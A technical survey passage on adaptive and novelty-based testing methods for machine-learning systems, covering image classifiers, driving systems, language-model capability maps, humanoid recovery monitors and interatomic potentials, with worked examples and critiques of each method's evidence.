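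The proxy was less useful on the driving scenarios, where its correlation with the surrogate's predictions in the failure regions was only about 0.15. On the vehicle detector, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of failures that the surrogate could recognise from 18% to 49%.

Promoting variety reduced the share of tests that exposed failures. On the vehicle detector, 24% of the full method's tests exceeded a moderate severity level. Without the two steps that promote variety, 32% did, but those failures were much more alike. Selecting for variety alone gave the widest spread, but only 11% of tests exceeded that level. Moss and colleagues' method had the same tradeoff between exploration and failure sampling.

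Choosing conditions unlike those already tested requires a measure of distance between conditions. Each driving scenario is encoded as 384 numbers, and two scenarios with similar numbers may still differ in the one detail that causes a failure. Parashar and colleagues list this dependence on the representation among the method's limitations.

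## Searching large input spaces and those without named parameters

Gaussian process searches work best with a few named parameters. Testers need many more to describe a traffic scene and everything an obstacle detector might report about it, and photographs and exam questions have none. When there are many parameters, testers can evolve the test conditions without fitting a surrogate. With images and text, they first have to divide the inputs into regions.

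### Novelty search

An evolutionary search that rewards only failure tends to fill its population with variations on the first bad failure it finds. Novelty search instead scores each candidate by how much it differs from its nearest neighbours among the candidates already kept, so the population spreads out.

Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, used novelty search to test image networks. The tool, Enki, came out of Langford's doctoral work with Betty Cheng at Michigan State University. It deals with conditions that the training images lack but that a tester can simulate, such as a raindrop on the camera lens. The tester writes a function

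$$x' = T(g, x)$$

that turns a clear image $x$ into an altered image $x'$, where $g$ holds the settings of the condition. For a raindrop, these are its horizontal and vertical position, its radius and its blur. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Breed ten new settings from the ones whose effects were most unusual.
2. Apply each setting to a sample of training images and run the network on them.
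3. Record the network's behaviour as a list of numbers $p$. These are its F1 score for each class, the share of its neurons that became active, and which neurons those were.
4. Compute the setting's novelty, which is the average distance from $p$ to the $k$ most similar behaviours in the archive. Langford used $k = 3$.
5. Add the most novel settings to the archive, and drop the least novel ones when it holds more than 50.

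Suppose, to simplify, that behaviour is just accuracy, that $k$ is 2, and that the archive holds settings on which the network scored 90%, 88%, 85% and 40%. A new setting with 87% accuracy is 1 and 2 points from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.5. A setting with 60% accuracy is 20 and 25 points from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 22.5.

Two raindrops that look almost identical can both enter the archive if the network reacts to them differently. In one search, the archive began with drops scattered over the image. After 30 generations it consisted mainly of large drops near the centre, which gave the widest range of accuracy. A developer can use this result, for example, by photographing scenes with real drops of that size in that position on the lens.

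### What Enki found, and what retraining achieved

Langford tried Enki on two networks. One sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 91% accuracy. The other found 88% of the objects in street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. For comparison, Langford also altered images with random settings and with DeepTest, which searches for alterations that activate as many neurons as possible. The table shows how many percentage points lower each network scored on Enki's images.

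| Condition | Classifier accuracy, against random | Classifier accuracy, against DeepTest | Detector recall, against random | Detector recall, against DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| All three | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

DeepTest assumes that activating more of a network's neurons exposes more errors. But dim or low-contrast images activated fewer neurons and caused more errors, so searching for high activation led away from the failures. For raindrops, Langford found no clear link between activation and errors.

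The gaps of around 50 points are less impressive than they look, because the brightness setting went down to 0, which gives a black image. A search for varied behaviour is likely to keep some nearly black images, which no classifier could label. The raindrop results are easier to interpret, although the largest drop still covers a quarter of the classifier's tiny input image. Enki also does not account for the operational profile, so the error rate over its archive does not estimate the failure rate in operation.

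For retraining, Langford trained networks of the same design from scratch and altered about half of the training images in each pass with settings from the archive. Other networks trained in the same way on random settings. Both kinds of retraining raised performance on altered images. Langford then compared the networks' robustness, which for one image is

$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{\max_g D\big(P(x),\, P(T(g, x))\big)},$$

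where $P$ is the network's output and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is high if even the most disruptive setting hardly changes the output.

Enki's settings gave a more robust network than random settings in all eight comparisons (two networks and four conditions). For the classifier, retraining with Enki raised robustness by 2.7 to 5.0, but its lead over random retraining was only 0.5 to 1.7. Subtracting that lead from the total gain suggests that random settings alone would have provided 66% to 83% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from showing the network the new condition at all. The detector's results are harder to interpret because its raindrop figures imply that retraining on random drops made it less robust than no retraining, yet Langford reports that the original network was the least robust.

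The robustness measure also doesn't depend on whether the output is correct, so a network that classifies a deer as a dog both with and without the raindrop gets a very high score.

Enki needs a simulation of every condition it explores. It can reveal that dim light and a raindrop are worse together than apart, but it can't test snow unless someone writes a function that adds it. A generative network can learn to add snow from real snowy photographs, but Langford points out that the tester then needs a good collection of them and has less control over the result.

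### Evolving scenarios and component outputs together

A wrong output from a component can be harmless. If a car's obstacle detector mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian, the car still stops. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of traffic scenario and detector output that make the whole vehicle unsafe (*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, 2023). Their method, MLCSHE, replaces the detector's output with invented output, so the results apply to any detector installed later.

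MLCSHE keeps one population of scenarios and another of output sequences. It cannot score a member of either population alone, so it pairs each member with several from the other population, simulates the pairs, and gives each member the score of its best pair. The two populations cooperate, whereas in Bongard and Lipson's algorithm the tests evolve to expose disagreements among the models. A small archive for each population keeps its best member and a few others that differ from it.

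Pedestrians in the simulator move at random, and two nearly identical cases can end differently, so no sharp line separates safe from unsafe. Sharifi and colleagues call a region unsafe if more than a share $p_{th}$ of the cases in it break the safety rule. To judge whether a case $x$ lies near the edge of such a region, MLCSHE looks at all the simulated cases within a fixed distance of $x$ and computes a confidence interval, from $L$ to $U$, for the share of unsafe cases among them. The fitness is

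$$F(x) = \frac{\max\big(|U - p_{th}|,\ |L - p_{th}|\big)}{\max(p_{th},\, 1 - p_{th})},$$

and lower values are better. In the researchers' own example, $p_{th}$ is 5%. A case whose interval runs from 5% to 15% has a fitness of $0.10/0.95 = 0.105$. For an interval from 40% to 60%, the fitness is $0.55/0.95 = 0.579$, which is much further from the boundary.

The experiment used Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule was to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front, and $p_{th}$ was 10%. Seven numbers described the scenario, including the weather and the density of pedestrians. Another 22 described the paths of up to two obstacles that the detector supposedly saw. Sharifi and colleagues compared MLCSHE with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolved all 29 numbers together. They ran each method ten times, with about 1,300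 simulations per run. Each simulation took around five minutes, and the whole experiment took more than 1,800 hours of computing.

They counted the cases that had fitness below a chosen limit and differed from each other by more than a chosen distance. The table shows the average counts for a distance of 0.2, where the greatest possible distance is 1.

| Fitness limit | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
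|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

The fitness depends on both where the boundary is and how many simulations lie near a case. With 95% intervals, even 1,300 simulations in one neighbourhood could not bring it below about 0.018, which explains the zeros in the first row. Getting below 0.03 takes roughly 460 simulations in one neighbourhood. Only the genetic algorithm got that low, presumably because its population bunches together. Sharifi and colleagues also attribute its lead there to a closer search of one region.

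By contrast, the loosest limit, in the last row, may count some cases that are nowhere near a hazard, because a neighbourhood with ten simulations, all of them safe, already has a fitness of 0.197. The row for 0.10 is a better guide, because an entirely safe neighbourhood cannot score below 0.11. At that limit, MLCSHE found three times as many distinct cases as the genetic algorithm. At 0.05 it found about twice as many, but the difference (p = 0.049) was not significant at the 1% level the researchers had set.

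Sharifi and colleagues intend the boundary for monitors that watch a vehicle in operation and intervene when the detector's output comes close to the boundary. A tester can also use the boundary to learn which errors matter in an existing detector, but that detector will never produce some of the hazardous outputs. The tester still has to find out whether the detector produces any hazardous outputs, and on which inputs.

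### Groups of images and texts

A tester often has a large pool of photographs or product reviews but can label only some of them. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, proposed the first algorithm for choosing which inputs to label to find "unknown unknowns", errors that a model makes with high confidence. In their running example, the training images show black dogs and white or brown cats. The model learns to classify by colour and confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

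The method first divides the inputs into groups that it can describe. It takes all the inputs that the model confidently assigned to one class, such as "cat", and lists simple descriptions that each fit some of them, for instance that an image contains one visual feature and lacks another. It then picks descriptions one at a time until every input belongs to a group. It gives priority to short descriptions, and to groups whose members have similar features and confidence scores but differ from the members of other groups.

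A bandit algorithm then decides which group the next label should come from. The name refers to a gambler who must choose among slot machines without knowing how often each one pays out. For each group $i$ the algorithm computes

$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from the group so far, $N_i$ the number of labels spent on it and $N$ the number spent on all groups. A confident error earns a reward of 1, a correct answer earns 0, and the algorithm subtracts a small amount for the cost of labelling. It takes the next input at random from the group with the highest score.

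Suppose ten labels in group A have revealed four errors, and two labels in group B have revealed none. Ignoring labelling costs, A scores $0.4 + 0.70 = 1.10$ and B scores $0 + 1.58 = 1.58$, so B gets the next label. If the next four labels in B reveal no errors, B's score falls to 0.96 while A's rises slightly to 1.14, and the search returns to A.

Each input needs a label only once, so labelling gradually uses up the inputs in a group. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give a group's old results less weight as it empties. If a group had 50 unlabelled inputs when a result came in and has 25 now, that result counts half as much.

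The researchers tested the method on film-review sentences, objective and subjective sentences, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. For the Amazon reviews, the model was trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. For the other three sets, the researchers removed certain kinds of examples from the training data. The method's groups concentrated the confident errors more than random groups of the same sizes did, with entropy 32% to 37% lower. The new bandit algorithm lost the least reward of those tried on three of the four sets, while an existing algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

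On the pictures, the full method also beat labelling at random, labelling the least confident predictions first, and labelling the pictures furthest from the training data. The last approach used the training data, which the full method did not need. One group consisted of white chihuahuas, another of white cats and a third of brown dogs. White cats had appeared in the training data, and the search soon selected few pictures from that group.

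These tests suited the method because it assumes that errors cluster, and removing one kind of example from the training data produces clustered errors. The threshold for "high confidence" was also 65%, which is not very high for a model choosing between two classes.

In 2018, Bansal and Weld objected that Lakkaraju and colleagues' rule gives the same reward for every confident error, whatever the search has already found. The search gets as much reward for a twenty-first white chihuahua as for the first brown dog, although the developer learns almost nothing from the chihuahua. Bansal and Weld proposed scoring the whole set of discovered errors by how well it covers the inputs expected in use. An input counts as covered to the extent that it resembles an error in the set, so the first brown dog raises the score much more than another chihuahua does. Lakkaraju and colleagues had themselves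 suggested reducing the reward for a type of error once the search has found enough examples. The coverage score depends heavily on how a tester measures resemblance, which is hard to do well for images and text.

### Mapping what a language model can do

A language model can attempt almost any task that someone can write down, so a tester has to invent the regions and tests as well as choose among them. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) use a second language model for this in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*. In their system, ACE, OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into ten areas and 78 narrower capabilities, such as factoring expressions. It then wrote and checked 8,529 problems, about 109 for each capability.

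To choose tests adaptively, ACE needs a measure of how similar capabilities are. A text encoder turns the description of each capability into 512 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A second algorithm reduces these to two, which serve as the parameters that the input space otherwise lacks. ACE then fits a Gaussian process to the model's scores on the tested capabilities and uses it to predict the scores on the others.

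Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which capability to test next. The first picks the capability whose predicted score has the highest variance, and the second picks the one that would most reduce the average variance over all untested capabilities. They set aside half of the 78 capabilities, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on two random ones from the other half, and then used each rule to choose further ones to test. The error in the predicted scores for the unseen capabilities fell at a similar rate under both rules. The second rule reduced the predicted uncertainty faster, but its predictions were no more accurate.

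The comparison does not show how much either rule gains over picking capabilities at random. Both rules choose capabilities by variance alone and do not target failures. The scores are also noisy. If a model's true accuracy on a capability is 80%, its score on 109 problems will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, so even a perfect map would appear to have errors of that size.

The problems were fairly reliable. Afkanpour and colleagues solved 180 of them by hand and found that o4-mini's check had accepted only one with a wrong solution and rejected 14 that were correct. But many problems within a capability were very similar, so a good score may reflect a narrower ability than the capability's name suggests.

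*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a hierarchy of skills from a model's results on an existing benchmark, and does not choose new tests. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question requires. A clustering algorithm groups these descriptions, then keeps dividing the groups until it reaches single questions. The language model then names every group. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, this showed that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

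EvalTree reports a group as a weakness if its accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the user sets, and if the same holds for each of its larger subgroups. The second condition keeps it from reporting all of algebra as a weakness when the problem is only in abstract algebra. The significance test makes weaknesses in small groups hard to detect. With a threshold of 50%, a group with 14 right answers out of 40 is just significant at the 5% level. A group with 3 out of 10 has lower accuracy but isn't significant, because a model with 50% accuracy would do that badly about 17% of the time. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the large number of groups they test, so some of the reported weaknesses will be due to chance.

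Zeng and colleagues tested whether the map holds for unseen questions by building the tree from one part of a benchmark and placing the remaining questions in it according to their descriptions. On four benchmarks, accuracy was generally below the threshold for new questions placed in weak groups and above it for those placed in strong groups. Accuracy was lower still on the questions picked out with stricter thresholds. They report the same pattern for questions from a different source, for example when they built the tree from MATH and tested it with questions from a college mathematics set. This is better evidence for a map than ACE's because it covers several kinds of task and a change of source. However, the results are averages over groups, and a weak group still contains many questions that the model gets right.

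EvalTree also found groups in which the grading was flawed. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In a group about sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A tester who relied on the votes alone would have recorded a failure region where GPT-4 was behaving as its developers intended.

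A tester could combine the two approaches by letting a bandit algorithm choose which branch of such a tree to test next. This would suit models that have no large benchmark yet.

### How the representation shapes the regions

All of these methods need a way to tell whether two tests are alike, and the regions they find depend on it. The invented runway detector described earlier fails on 60% of images taken in low sun, which make up 2% of all images, and on 1% of the rest. If a tester groups the images by lighting, one group has a failure rate of 60% and a bandit algorithm soon finds it. If the tester groups them by airport, and low sun is equally common at each, every group has a failure rate of 2.2% and the algorithm does no better than chance. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that their method assumes the available features can describe the errors. They also found that groups formed from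 both features and confidence scores concentrated the errors much more than groups formed from either alone.

Learned representations carry the same risk, but it is harder to see. Afkanpour and colleagues tried two algorithms for flattening their 512 numbers into a map and used the one that separated the areas of mathematics more clearly. They take the grouping by area as evidence that the encoder captures meaning, but the text they gave it included the name of each capability's area, so some grouping was inevitable. Neighbouring topics also need not be equally hard for a model. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations may fail on long problems in every area, and a map arranged by topic would scatter those failures across all of them.

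The distance measure has a similar influence in an evolutionary search. MLCSHE averages two distances, one over the categories in a case (such as the weather) and one over its numbers (such as an obstacle's position). At least 20 of the 29 values are numbers, so changing a category moves a case at least twice as far as the largest possible change in a number. A search that keeps only cases far apart will therefore favour new categories over new positions. The count of distinct cases depends just as much on the required distance. At a fitness limit of 0.10, MLCSHE found an average of 166.8 distinct cases with a distance of 0.1 and 17.9 with a distance of 0.3. It found more than the genetic algorithm at both distances, so the ranking was the same, though the counts mean little in themselves. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that a different encoding could change how well each method performs.

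Testers can also disagree about what should be diverse. Enki selects for varied behaviour, even if the inputs are fifty similar raindrops in the middle of the image. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) instead searched CARLA for risky driving scenes that differed from each other, and measured diversity by the number of clusters the scenes formed. One of their methods samples at random until it finds a risky scene and then tries others close to it, and another extends Gaussian process search. These methods found high-risk scenes in 83% and 92% of their tests, compared with 66% for random sampling. A scene counted as high-risk if its score exceeded 95% of the scores in an earlier set. That threshold was evidently low here, since two thirds of random scenes exceeded it.

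Searching for varied scenes helps a tester find out how much of the operational design domain the failures occupy, while searching for varied behaviour helps reveal different ways of failing, as long as the measure of behaviour captures them. Enki describes behaviour with ten F1 scores for the classifier and one entry for every neuron. If all entries count equally, the neuron entries far outweigh the F1 scores, and the search mostly collects different patterns of neuron activity, many of which may not affect the output.

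A tester can check a representation before relying on it. Comparing its groups with random groups of the same sizes, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did, shows whether they concentrate failures. Testing weak regions on new questions, as Zeng and colleagues did, shows whether they stay weak. Repeating the search with a different encoder or distance measure shows which regions depend on that choice. None of these checks can rule out a pattern that none of the representations tried captures, so it is worth using some of the labels on inputs drawn at random from the whole pool. If the model fails on these almost as often as on inputs from the highest-ranked groups, the grouping does not capture whatever the failures have in common.

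## Reaching uncertain states in systems that move

A tester can set a runway detector's distance and glide slope directly, and can pick any photograph from a pool to show an image classifier. A walking robot is harder to test because its state includes the angle and speed of every joint, and many combinations of these are physically impossible. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* that small errors in a hand-set pose often leave one solid object inside another, such as a foot inside the floor. The simulator then computes unrealistic forces that corrupt the data. Simulated materials have the same problem, because atoms placed at random often overlap. To examine an unusual state, the tester therefore has to find a path to it from a state the simulator has already produced.

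### Mapping when a humanoid can still recover

Feng and colleagues studied a balancing policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The policy takes over when another program, such as one for walking, gets the robot into trouble. This only helps if the robot can still recover, so they wanted a monitor that predicts recovery from the current state. The monitor estimates

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{0 \le k \le K} g(x_k)\Big],$$

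where $x_k$ is the state $k$ steps after $x$, and $g$ measures how far the robot is from standing still and upright. They used 150 steps, or three seconds. If $g$ is 0 for a robot standing still and 1 otherwise, $V$ is the probability that the policy fails to recover. The balancing policy stays fixed, so $V$ is a surrogate of failure like those described earlier.

The search works as follows:

1. Run the balancing policy from a narrow set of starting states, such as standing upright with some sideways speed, and record what happens.
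2. Train a network to predict $V$, and estimate the uncertainty $\sigma$ of its predictions.
3. Train a separate exploration policy to drive the robot into states with high $\sigma$, while avoiding states that the network confidently predicts to be unrecoverable.
4. Run the exploration policy from recorded states, and save up to five uncertain states from each run.
5. Run the balancing policy from each saved state, add the results to the record, and return to step 2.
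6. Stop when a round yields too few new starting states or the budget runs out.

To estimate $\sigma$, a second network learns to copy the first one's predictions, but its output includes a fixed random function that training cannot change. The second network learns to cancel out this function on recorded states, so the two networks agree there, but it has not learned to do so on unfamiliar states. The gap between their predictions is $\sigma$. In the experiments, this worked at least as well as an ensemble of three networks and took less computation.

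The invented states below show how the exploration policy treats different predictions when the thresholds are 0.5 for $V$ and 0.1 for $\sigma$.

| State | Predicted $V$ | $\sigma$ | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.02 | Known to be recoverable, so neither a target nor off limits |
| B | 0.9 | 0.02 | Off limits |
| C | 0.9 | 0.30 | Target |

C is a target even though its predicted value is as bad as B's, because that prediction may be wrong. Without the rule against states like B, the exploration policy could knock the robot over and keep collecting fallen poses, which are all unfamiliar but rarely useful.

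Training labels for $V$ that are quick to compute can be too high when the outcome is uncertain. One such label is the smaller of the lowest $g$ in a short stretch of motion and the network's own prediction for what follows. Suppose the lowest $g$ so far is 0.5, and from here the robot is equally likely to recover fully ($g = 0$) or fall ($g = 1$). The true value is the average of 0 and 0.5, which is 0.25, but the label is 0.5 because the average future is also 0.5. Feng and colleagues therefore add some labels that average many complete runs from the same state.

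### Coverage, horizon and the humanoid results

Feng and colleagues first tried the method on two small simulated systems, a point moving in a plane and a car that can steer but not change speed. For both, they could estimate which states were truly recoverable by running 1,000 trials from each state on a grid. They measured coverage, the share of truly recoverable states that the monitor marks as recoverable with low uncertainty.

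On the car, exploring with random actions gave a coverage of 0.27. Adding a constant bias to the random actions in each run, which carries the car further, gave 0.41, and the trained exploration policy gave 0.66. The point was easier to move around, and coverage was about 0.86 for both random methods and 0.94 for the trained policy. When Feng and colleagues also let the exploration policy push the car sideways, coverage rose from 0.66 to 0.92. This gain was about as large as the trained policy's gain over biased random actions, so a tester should choose the controls as carefully as the algorithm.

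The exploration horizon, or how many steps ahead the policy learns to plan, also affects coverage. On the car, horizons of one and five steps gave coverages of 0.61 and 0.60, and ten steps (0.2 seconds) gave 0.75. A very short horizon misses uncertain states that take several coordinated steps to reach. Feng and colleagues report that with much longer horizons, the search narrowed to a few distant, extremely unfamiliar states and took far more computing time. The exact figures deserve some caution, since the comparison with random exploration gave 0.66 for the same car.

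Noisy labels make exploration less efficient. When each complete-run label came from a single run, coverage on the point system was only 0.49, although the search collected about 487,000 starting states. With 100 runs per label, coverage was 0.94 from about 61,000 starting states. The precision and F1 scores imply that the single-run monitor still recognised about 84% of the recoverable states, but its uncertainty remained high for many of them. Ansari and colleagues produced the same confusion of noise with missing data in ensembles.

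The humanoid's state has 69 numbers, and controlling the whole body would have made exploration too inefficient, so the exploration policy had only seven controls. Six adjusted the robot's hip joints as it walked, and one pushed its torso forward or backward with up to 50 newtons. Thirty rounds took about six hours. Feng and colleagues then tested the monitor on states produced by one-second pushes of 100 newtons on the pelvis, torso or feet. Over the rounds, the share of recoverable states that the monitor classified correctly rose from 67% to 89%, and from 43% to 87% among the hardest states. About 94% of the states it classified as recoverable were recoverable.

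They also used the monitor to trigger the balancing policy while a simulated robot walked and was pushed. With the strongest pushes, falls dropped from 12.2% to 8.9% of trials for a normal walking policy. For a walking policy with severe sensor faults, falls dropped from 47.8% to 20.8%, but the monitor triggered the balancing policy in 95% of those trials, so most of the improvement came from the balancing policy. With no pushes or very gentle ones, the monitor never interrupted the normal walking policy.

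The humanoid results don't include a comparison with random exploration, so the trained policy's advantage there is unproven. The tests on the physical robot were demonstrations and didn't report failure rates. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitor's values are not calibrated. The monitor treats every state that remains uncertain as unrecoverable, which is a safer error than treating an unrecoverable state as recoverable.

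### Exploring to learn how a system moves

Other explorers look for states where a model of the system's motion is uncertain. Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, present COMBRL, which learns such a model and repeatedly chooses the policy that maximises

$$\int_0^T \frac{r(x,u) + \lambda\,\sigma(x,u)}{1+\lambda}\,dt.$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about how the system moves from state $x$ under control $u$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The policy pursues only the task when $\lambda = 0$ and approaches pure exploration as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

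COMBRL adds up uncertainty along the whole path, whereas Feng and colleagues' policy is meant to reach a state whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Suppose one path has uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has 0.4 at all four steps. COMBRL would rank the second path higher, with a total of 1.6 against 1.2, but a search for any state above 0.5 would select the first. COMBRL also has no rule against hopeless states, though the task reward may happen to discourage them.

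Iten and colleagues tested COMBRL on seven standard control tasks, then used the learned models for new tasks, such as moving away from a target instead of towards it. Pure exploration worked best on the new task in all seven environments, while a balance of reward and exploration generally worked best on the original task. On two simpler problems, COMBRL matched or beat an earlier method that used about three times as much computation. They also prove that pure exploration reduces the model's uncertainty at a known rate, assuming that the uncertainty estimate is well calibrated. Gaussian processes can meet this assumption under suitable conditions, but neural networks may need recalibration.

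This kind of exploration helps a tester who lacks a simulator. It is a less direct way to find failures, because a controller can fail even when the system's motion is fully known, for example when a robot is leaning at 60 degrees.

### Steering towards a chosen state

A tester who knows which state to examine still needs a way to reach it. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) does this for systems with neural network controllers by adjusting the starting state. It trains a network to predict which way to shift the start so that the state at a later time $t$ moves in a desired direction. The search simulates one run, measures the gap between the state reached and the target, and shifts the start to close a fraction $s$ of that gap. After $p$ such shifts, it runs a new simulation to correct accumulated errors.

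With perfect predictions, each new simulation would multiply the gap by $1 - sp$. With $s = 0.1$ and $p = 5$, the gap would halve each time, so eight simulations would shrink a gap of 1 to below 0.004. Goyal and colleagues tried the method on 20 systems with two to six state variables. The remaining gap averaged 0.3% to 3.9% of the initial gap after 4 to 17 simulations. With their earlier method, NeuralExplorer, it averaged 4.3% to 22.5% after 10 to 30.

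They also used the method to look for violations of safety rules, with a point in the unsafe region as the target. On one four-variable system it needed three simulations on average, compared with 95 for S-TaLiRo, a widely used tool that searches partly at random. These counts leave out the 440 simulated runs used to train each system's network, although a tester can reuse the network for other targets. The method can fail badly on chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the starting state completely changes the outcome.

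In one system, NExG reached 137 of 200 targets. For most of the other 63, the search ended at the edge of the permitted starting states, which suggests that no permitted start leads to those targets. NExG does not choose its own targets, so an uncertainty estimate or a coverage measure would have to supply them.

*Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) chooses targets by coverage. To score coverage, it places a bell-shaped curve over every visited state and measures the total area under the curves, counting overlaps once. In the paper's example, two distant states score 2.0, and a third state close to one of them raises the score only to about 2.6. The method fits a simple linear model to earlier runs, samples a target from a poorly covered area, and uses the model to choose controls that steer the system towards it. The new runs then improve the model.

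During training, each target must lie inside a box around all the existing data but outside the regions that enclose each cluster of that data. Targets too close to existing data add nothing, and the model cannot steer reliably to targets too far away. On a simulated car, this rule gave a coverage score of 2,177, compared with 1,267 for targets drawn from anywhere in the box.

The finished method scored about 2,450 on the car, against 300 for random controls. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it scored 5,500 against 2,300. Since the method optimises this score, the results show that it spreads its tests well, but not that it finds more failures. S-TaLiRo scored much lower on both systems, but it searches for rule violations, and its objective doesn't reward spreading tests out.

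### Simulating atoms until the models disagree

Materials scientists use a similar loop on a much larger scale. They train interatomic potentials, models that predict the force on each atom from its neighbours' positions. The labels come from quantum calculations, usually density functional theory, which are too slow for long simulations. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, surveyed more than seventy studies and found that choosing which configurations to label often cuts the number of quantum calculations tenfold.

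The DP-GEN software, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *DP-GEN*, automates the loop. It trains an ensemble, typically of four networks. One network's forces then move the atoms in a simulation, and at regular intervals the software measures how much the ensemble disagrees:

$$\epsilon = \max_i \sqrt{\big\langle \| F_i - \langle F_i \rangle \|^2 \big\rangle},$$

where $F_i$ is the predicted force on atom $i$ and the angle brackets mean an average over the networks. If four networks predict forces of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å) on an atom, all in the same direction, the disagreement for that atom is 0.11. The formula takes the atom with the largest disagreement, so a problem in one spot doesn't vanish in an average over the whole material.

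DP-GEN sends a configuration for labelling only if the networks' disagreement, $\epsilon$, lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the networks agree so closely that a quantum calculation would probably add little. Above the upper one, the configuration is probably unphysical, for example because two atoms are much too close. Such configurations are common in the first rounds, when the simulations use inaccurate networks to move the atoms. *Deep Learning of Accurate Force Field of Ferroelectric HfO2* (2020) adds that the quantum calculation may fail to converge on them. After labelling, the software retrains the networks and simulates again, until $\epsilon$ is below the lower threshold in all sampled configurations.

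For copper, Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.20 eV/Å. They started with short, cold simulations and worked up to twice the melting temperature and 50,000 times atmospheric pressure. Over 48 rounds, the simulations produced 25 million configurations, and the team labelled 7,646 of them (0.03%). The final model agreed well with quantum calculations on a range of properties, including the energies of three crystal structures that the team had not deliberately explored.

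The right thresholds depend on the material. *Pressure-regulated mechanochemistry at lithium metal-sulfide electrolyte interfaces* (2026) uses about 0.03 to 0.15 eV/Å for pure lithium but 0.15 to 0.35 eV/Å where lithium reacts with a battery electrolyte. *Protonic thermoelectric effect of Superionic H2O and magnetic field generation* (2026), a study of water deep inside Uranus and Neptune, uses 0.3 to 0.8 eV/Å. A disagreement of 0.2 eV/Å is too high to label in copper, worth labelling at the lithium-electrolyte interface, and low enough to ignore in the planetary water.

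Raising the lower threshold reduces the number of calculations but can leave larger errors. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test on lithium that measured extrapolation instead of disagreement. Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of quantum calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error hardly changed, but the largest error rose.

The upper threshold resembles Bongard and Lipson's test bank, since both keep very hard cases away from models that can't yet learn from them. The bank stores those cases for later, but DP-GEN discards them, so a later simulation has to reach them again. Discarding them makes sense when building a model, but a safety tester would want to know whether the real material can enter those states, because the model is least reliable there.

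The number of labels varies widely between projects. *Machine learning potential as a guide for eutectic in ultra-refractory multicomponent ceramics* (2026) reports convergence after 20 rounds with 4,500 configurations, while *First-Principles Atomistic Structure and Dynamics of Polyethylene During High-Pressure Radical Polymerization* (2026) needed 99,074. Some methods check uncertainty at every step and pause the simulation when they need a label. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a 2026 example in which a simulation of aluminium being heated needed 500 quantum calculations in its first 25 picoseconds and only 69 in the next 225.

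Disagreement predicts error less well than some early users hoped. *Deep Potentials for Materials Science* (2022) calls it a good indicator of a model's prediction error, but Chepkasov and colleagues cite several recent comparisons in which disagreement and error were only weakly correlated. In at least one case, training on randomly chosen configurations produced a better model than training on actively chosen ones.

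### Missing states and false ones

All these methods can test a model only on the states they reach. This matters most for atomic models, because the model under test also determines how the simulated atoms move. If it wrongly predicts that an arrangement is unstable, the atoms may never settle into it. The networks' predictions for that arrangement are then never compared, and the loop can stop without correcting the error.

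Chepkasov and colleagues report that Kang and colleagues found such errors in 2025. Kang and colleagues trained models of 112 materials. Average errors on the test data were very small, but the models of about 9% of the materials got rare events wrong. The model of copper iodide missed a defect that forms spontaneously, and the model of AgGaSe2 produced a stable arrangement that doesn't exist. Kang and colleagues corrected both models by favouring uncertain configurations, penalising those with implausibly high predicted energy, and adding 300 to 330 quantum calculations.

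Pushing the atoms towards configurations where the models disagree can help a simulation reach states it would otherwise miss. In a 2023 experiment on acetylacetone, a small organic molecule, ordinary simulation at 350 kelvin produced no proton transfers within the molecule. Adding the push at the same temperature produced 90 in half a nanosecond, while heating the molecule to 620 kelvin without the push produced 48.

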